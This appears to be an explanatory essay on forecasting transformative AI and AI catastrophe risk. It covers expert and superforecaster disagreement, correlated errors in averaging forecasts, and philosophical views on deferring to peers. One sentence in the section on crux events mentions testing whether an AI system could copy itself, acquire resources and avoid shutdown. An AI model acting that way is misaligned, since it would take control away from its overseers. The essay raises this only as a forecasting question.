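In 2022 the Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether discussion would bring forecasters closer to agreement. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, first alone and then in teams. The Institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts.

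AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end of the tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. IDM gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the superforecasters' estimate.

One possible reason was that the participants hadn't engaged deeply enough with each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) describes a more intensive project to find the main reasons why 22 superforecasters and specialists disagreed. Half were worried about AI and half were sceptical. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and looking for questions that might change their minds. The Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

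The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median stayed near 0.1%, ending at 0.12%. Each group came to understand the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaging over the possible results, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

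The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics put the risk of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The sceptics mostly expected change to come more slowly, leaving people more time to respond.

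*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with 25 AI researchers. They broadly agreed that AI would become better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI research, but disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop AI without help. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for internal use. If they are right, outside experts will know less about the most advanced AI just as their opinions become more important.

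### Why a thousand experts may count as three

Averaging many forecasts cancels out the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors that everybody shares. If n experts' errors each have variance s², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For n independent experts, it would be s²/n. The group is therefore worth

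n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. A thousand experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 carry the weight of 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3 independent ones.

| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, increasing the number of experts from ten to 1,000 makes their average estimate only slightly more accurate. Suppose each researcher's estimate of an arrival date has a typical error of 30 years. The average of 1,580 estimates would have a typical error of about nine months if the errors were independent, but about 16 years if their correlation were 0.3.

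Nobody knows how correlated the experts' errors are, because measuring this would require many similar forecasts whose outcomes we already know. The correlation is probably well above zero, since AI researchers read the same papers, try the same models and answer the same survey questions. If the wording of a question moves everybody's answer by ten years, surveying another thousand people won't remove that shift.

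The same caution applies to agreement between forecasting methods. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They are partly right, but the methods aren't fully independent. A surprisingly good AI model can change a researcher's survey answer, a Metaculus forecast and the assumptions of a formal model in the same month.

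### Combining two forecasts

Even two honest forecasts don't have an obvious average. The participants in the 2023 project ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to average log-odds, the logarithms of the odds:

1. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.0012/0.9988 = 0.0012.
2. Their natural logarithms are −1.39 and −6.72, which average −4.06.
3. Converting back gives odds of about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%.

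The ordinary average is about six times as high as this, so the choice of method matters.

The ordinary average makes sense if you think one group is right and the other wrong, but can't tell which. You then have a 50% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 50% chance of facing almost none, which comes to 10%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if you think both groups have partly misjudged the same evidence, one overestimating the risk and the other underestimating it.

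The methods differ in how much influence they give extreme views. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the ordinary average would still be 10%, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.05%. A single forecast of exactly zero would pull the log-odds average to zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

Neither method is right if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors each start with even odds that a patient has a disease, run independent tests, and each arrive at 80%. Each test multiplied the odds by four, so together they multiply them by 16, which gives 94%. If both doctors read the same test result, the answer is still 80%. You therefore need to know why the experts believe what they do, as well as how confident they are.

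### How accurate the panels have been

Panels have often underestimated recent AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted how well AI would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI systems achieved, and that the superforecasters had given even lower probabilities.

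The three results were not independent, because one general improvement in language models could raise all three scores, so they are closer to one large forecasting mistake than to three separate ones. If they had been independent, a forecaster with well-judged probabilities would see all three happen only about 2% of the time.

The Institute found a similar error in a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach an important threshold in 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

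The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake. In spring 2026, the Institute asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The record then had to rise another 10% in more than seven months to match the median forecast. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

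Not all forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores. As a group, the forecasters in the 2025 Epoch AI study predicted scores that were too high. Benchmarks are also a poor test of economic forecasts, since an economist can underestimate AI's scores and still be right about economic growth.

The panel's record is still a reason to move its AGI date somewhat earlier. If AI progressed one and a half times as fast as the median expert expected, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to 16, and the date would move to 2042. That assumes the panel underestimated progress by the same factor on everything AGI requires, including skills that benchmarks don't measure.

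### When disagreement should lower confidence

Suppose someone has read both sides of the 2023 project and wants to put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%. If she assumes that one of the two groups' estimates is right, she has to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are the ones who have it right. Suppose someone else is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2030, while equally well-informed critics give it a 5% chance. To stay at 90% even after allowing for their view, he has to be about 94% sure that his judgement is better than theirs. Both may have good reasons for such confidence, but those reasons need to explain why so many capable people disagree.

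Wide disagreement therefore counts against both confident forecasts and confident dismissals. It doesn't make every date equally likely or mean that the right answer is halfway between the extremes. Most of the forecasts above give a substantial chance of human-level AI within a few decades, and few support near certainty of it arriving in the next two or three years.

Disagreement matters much less when people are answering different questions. If one researcher says AGI exists because chatbots can do many intellectual tasks, and another says it is decades away because robots can't yet do every job, they could agree about every fact. Asking both about the same test would show whether they agree. Disagreement also matters less when one side hasn't seen the important evidence, or when its estimate depends on an error anybody can check.

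Disagreement about one part of a forecast needn't weaken the others. Experts disagree about whether powerful AI would raise economic growth to 4% or 30%, but that is no reason to doubt a forecast that AI will soon complete longer programming tasks. Anyone who uses that forecast to predict explosive growth still has to argue separately that such AI would have that effect on the economy.

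## When to defer to others and when to trust one's own assessment

Suppose you have read the case for transformative AI within ten years and think it is 60% likely, while most informed people think it is about 10% likely (both figures are illustrative). You could keep your own estimate, adopt theirs, or choose one in between. Philosophers and forecasters have defended all three options.

### Ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

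Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same probabilities can't hold different estimates of an event once those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. The theorem holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence.

In one of his examples, two people each secretly toss the same coin once. The coin may be biased, and both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know about one head and one tail, so both say 1/2. Econlib (2015) quotes a passage in which the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion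 a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

Knowing each other's estimates isn't enough. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which we can picture as cards numbered 1 to 4. A dealer draws one card, and Nora and Ivan each estimate the chance that it is either the 1 or the 4. Nora learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ivan learns only whether it is the 4. The dealer has drawn the 1.

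1. Nora says 1/2. She would have said the same about a high card, so Ivan learns nothing.
2. Ivan knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. Nora already knew that it wasn't the 4, so she learns nothing either.
3. Nora says 1/2 again. If she had known that the card was high, Ivan's answer would have told her that it was the 3, and her estimate would have dropped to zero. Ivan now knows that the card is low.
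4. Ivan changes his estimate to 1/2.

Each could predict the other's estimate before they spoke, yet they disagreed. They agreed only after the conversation made their estimates common knowledge.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Nora's estimate is 1/2. Then she would say 1/2 whatever she had privately learned, as long as it was consistent with the common knowledge. The probability given only the common knowledge is an average of those estimates, so it must also be 1/2. If Ivan's estimate is common knowledge too, the same reasoning shows that it equals this probability, so it must be the same as Nora's.

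Real disagreements last longer, partly because an estimate may not show how much evidence is behind it. In the coin example, one head in one toss and three heads in four tosses both lead to an estimate of 2/3. Ideal reasoners could overcome this by exchanging revised estimates until they agreed, but a survey of AI experts usually collects only one set of answers from each person.

People may also start from different probabilities. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that only differences in information can justify differences in probability. Disagreement between people who respect each other may not be evidence against Harsanyi, since each may suspect the other of a systematic bias. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the worried and sceptical forecasters were still far apart after eight weeks of sharing evidence. Missing information can't easily explain such a large gap. They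 probably had different starting probabilities, or didn't fully trust each other's reasoning.

### Meeting an equal halfway

Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements between people with the same evidence. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, points out that the agreement theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that people with the same evidence would agree. He defines epistemic peers as people who know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, careful and free from bias.

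Suppose you and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads. You get $43 each and she gets $45. You have done this many times, and when you disagree, she is right as often as you are. Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that you should now think the two answers about equally likely. You can't say that she must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that assumes your answer is right. You have to use something other than the disputed calculation to judge who is more likely to have made a mistake.

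This rule doesn't require you to take every answer seriously. If your friend calculates a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can stay confident that she is wrong. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she probably hasn't done that check.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this approach the equal weight view and defends it by imagining a series of horse races. You and a friend each say which horse won, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. If you were 70% confident in your own answer whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would believe you had been right about 70 times, and so conclude that you were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because you would never have found out which horses won.

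If you average your 60% estimate with the 10% estimate of someone equally reliable, you get 35%. If nineteen equally reliable people each say 10%, the average of all twenty estimates is 12.5%. This assumes that everyone's errors are independent. If the nineteen sceptics' errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about three independent people, and the average is 22.5% if your own errors are independent of theirs.

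Elga argues that this would still let people hold firm opinions on controversial subjects, because they have fewer peers than they think. He defines a peer as somebody you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before considering abortion she expects Beth to be wrong about it too, which means Beth isn't her peer on this subject.

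Disagreements about AI are often tangled in the same way. Somebody with short timelines may think an economist is also wrong about whether AI can automate research, how fast robots will improve and whether a few hard tasks would hold up growth. Elga's reply would let both of them keep most of their confidence. He says people who disagree about only a few linked questions should still move towards each other. Forecasters who have answered the same short-range questions about AI have some common ground, because each can check how often the other was right.

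Another problem with the equal weight view is that anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it, because some capable philosophers reject it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*). This weakens the view's advice but still leaves a reason to follow it partway. If you thought the view had an even chance of being right, and would otherwise keep your 60%, you could average that with the 35% from equal weighting and settle at about 48%.

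### Keeping your own reading of the evidence

Kelly thinks that once you have studied the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement alone needn't change your mind, because what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If you have read the evidence correctly and your peer hasn't, only your belief is reasonable. You don't have to claim to be the better thinker in general, because one of two equally good thinkers can be right on a particular question, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a particular game.

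Kelly also worries about counting the same evidence twice. Insurance companies charge teenagers more because teenagers are, on average, reckless drivers. If a company could observe how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would no longer need to know her age. Similarly, if you have already examined all the evidence behind an economist's opinion, the opinion may add nothing. Kelly doesn't think this argument is decisive. But he argues that even if opinions count as extra evidence, two peers' opposite opinions may roughly cancel, leaving you to judge by the original evidence.

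The advice to trust your own assessment when the evidence supports it is hard to follow because you can't directly check whether it does. If you give transformative AI a 60% chance and the evidence supports that, you should keep your estimate, but if the evidence supports only 10%, your estimate was unreasonable from the start and your confidence doesn't justify it. You would probably feel equally sure in either case.

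Christensen's best reply is to add more people to the restaurant table. If seventeen expert calculators all get $45 and you stay just as sure of $43, you are being irrational, even if $43 is correct. He also imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she herself has been given a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She should have the dose checked even if she is in the 1% who get them right. Disagreement from other capable people is a similar warning that your reasoning may have gone wrong, though usually a much weaker one.

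Kelly and Christensen would agree on many real cases. Kelly says that you should give considerable weight to people who have more evidence or better judgement than you, so he wouldn't encourage a reader to hold out against specialists when she has read one alarming scenario and hasn't studied the evidence thoroughly. Neither philosopher would have her give much weight to a fund manager who has never considered transformative AI. They would disagree about, for example, an economist who has studied the case for explosive growth as carefully as she has and rejected it. Christensen would have her move about halfway toward the economist's estimate, while Kelly would let her keep her own if she had read the evidence correctly.

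### Starting from what informed people think

The philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed a stronger form of deference in *Common sense as a prior* (2013). He recommends starting with the opinions of a broad group of trustworthy people and changing your mind only in ways they would accept. You can still disagree with them if you think they would agree with you after seeing your evidence and trying to judge it accurately.

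For example, suppose a trustworthy group gives a claim odds of 1 to 100, and you then see evidence that seems to you 100 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By your own standards the odds are now even. But if the group would consider the evidence only five times as likely, you should stop at odds of 5 to 100, or about 5%. A reader who expects the technology soon should therefore ask whether scientists, officials and investors would raise their estimates if they had read what she has read. The sceptics in the 2023 project hardly changed their estimates, which is a discouraging sign, though the project's main question was about catastrophe rather than timelines.

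Gregory Lewis went further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that on most questions you should pay almost no attention to which view you find convincing and follow an idealised consensus of experts. One reason is that several people's judgements combined, like several measurements, are usually more accurate than one. Christensen also compares judgements to measurements. If your watch reads 4:10 and a friend's equally reliable watch reads 4:20, yours isn't more likely to be right just because it is on your wrist.

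Lewis recommends keeping two probabilities. Your probability "by my lights" comes from your own reading of the evidence, and your probability "all things considered" also accounts for what other people think. The first might be 60% and the second 15%. You would use the second to make decisions, but reporting both helps to prevent the information cascades described earlier. If everyone reported only the second, nobody could tell how many people had found the evidence convincing for themselves.

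### You still have to choose whom to follow

Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*. To defer, you have to use your own judgement to decide whose opinion counts. AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and laboratory staff would each give a different answer about AI. A commenter on Beckstead's essay joked that you could work out the correct answer first and then pick an elite group that agreed with it.

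Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He believed that its tight monetary policy was costing the country enormous sums, and he thinks the economy's improvement after the bank changed course in 2013 supports him. He got this view from economists who criticised the bank, whom he found more convincing than its officials, who had little to gain personally from getting the policy right. In his terms, the policy could be inadequate even though nobody could make money by correcting it. He thinks an outsider can often pick the right side in a dispute between experts, even if she could never have started it.

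Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that you shouldn't trust your own reasoning because deluded people trust theirs. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake, but that doesn't mean you can't tell when you are awake. This resembles Kelly's position. The case of the doctor who may have taken the drug is a good reply, because even if she is thinking clearly, she has specific evidence that she might not be.

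Lewis accepts that nobody can defer without using some judgement. But it is often easier to tell who is reliable than to answer a question yourself, and you can take advice about who is reliable too. You can choose a good heart surgeon without knowing how to operate. This answer works less well for AI timelines, because surgeons have track records in similar operations, while no forecaster has a track record of predicting industrial revolutions.

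His other answer is that the experts' faults matter only in comparison with yours. Economists may be slow to consider explosive growth, but an amateur who has read mostly people who expect it is biased too. Yudkowsky's examples show that outsiders sometimes notice large mistakes by experts, but a few famous cases don't justify trusting outsiders unless you also know how often outsiders who think they have noticed a mistake are wrong.

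### Five ways to compare experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could decide between two experts whose reasoning she can't fully follow, and listed five kinds of evidence she could use.

A novice who can't check an expert's premises can still see whether the expert answers the other side's objections, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only skill in debating. With AI, you could check whether someone who predicts explosive growth explains what would happen to tasks that machines can't do, and whether a sceptic explains why automated research wouldn't speed up progress. Vivid detail is a reason for caution. A scenario that needs ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of happening as described.

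Agreement from other experts adds no evidence if they would agree with a forecaster whether or not he was right. Ten people who took their AI timelines from the same scenario should count for little more than its writers. A sceptic who examined the evidence independently and then moved her forecast earlier should count for more, because she could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

Degrees, prizes and reviews by other specialists can help a novice decide whom to trust, but no university awards a degree in forecasting transformative AI. Machine learning researchers can judge whether someone understands the technology, economists can judge a growth model, and tournament organisers can score short-range forecasts. None of them can vouch for the whole forecast, so it makes sense to consult different people about different parts.

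**Interests and biases.** If only one of two experts would profit from being believed, a novice has some reason to trust the other more. This helps less with AI, because both sides have something at stake. Statements that go against a person's interests are more useful. You could give extra weight to the head of an AI company who said that progress had slowed, or to a critic of language models who admitted that the models had passed a test he had expected them to fail.

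**Track records.** Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but anybody can see whether she was right when the day comes. Goldman thought that novices could use records of such predictions to identify real experts. Suppose one AI forecaster gave a 50% chance to each of five test results, another gave each 20%, and all five happened. The results would favour the first forecaster by (0.5/0.2)⁵, or about 98 to 1, if they were independent, but by only 2.5 to 1 if one general improvement in AI produced all five.

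These tests pick out different people for different parts of the question. Suppose you follow forecasters who expect rapid progress and accept a 70% chance of human-level AI within ten years, but follow more cautious economists and accept a 15% chance that such AI, if built, would transform the economy in that time. Multiplying the two gives about a 10% chance of a transformed economy within ten years. You could agree with most people in the AI industry about the technology and still agree with most economists that a transformed economy is unlikely.

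### A low probability can still justify acting

Accepting other people's probability doesn't settle what you should do. If a precaution costs C and would save S in the event that transformative AI arrives, it is worth taking when

probability × S > C

so the probability has to be higher than C/S. The table applies this to a labour ministry, with invented costs and savings. It compares a minister who accepts the informed majority's 10%, one who goes halfway to 35% and one who keeps her own 60%.

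| Precaution | Cost | Saving if the AI arrives | Worth it above | At 10% | At 35% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and rehearse an emergency plan | $0.1bn | $10bn | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build a system to pay millions of unemployed people quickly | $1bn | $20bn | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start a large retraining programme | $5bn | $20bn | 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel most long-term building projects | $16bn | $20bn | 80% | No | No | No |

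At 10%, the payment system would save an expected $2 billion and cost $1 billion. The minister should build it even though she thinks there is a 90% chance that the country won't need it. Whether to defer matters only for the retraining programme. All three ministers would choose the plan and the payment system, so they could go ahead with both without first agreeing about AI timelines.

In the table, a dollar is equally valuable whatever happens. If mass unemployment halved people's incomes, and σ in the Ramsey rule is 1, a dollar saved then would be worth two today, and all the thresholds would halve. Cancelling the building projects would be worthwhile at 60% but not at 35%, so the decision would depend on whether the minister deferred.

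The minister would also need to know whether the precautions would work. AI researchers may have the best estimate of when the technology will arrive, but officials who have run unemployment offices probably know more about how quickly a new system could pay people. She might reasonably defer to the researchers about the date and to the officials about what to build.
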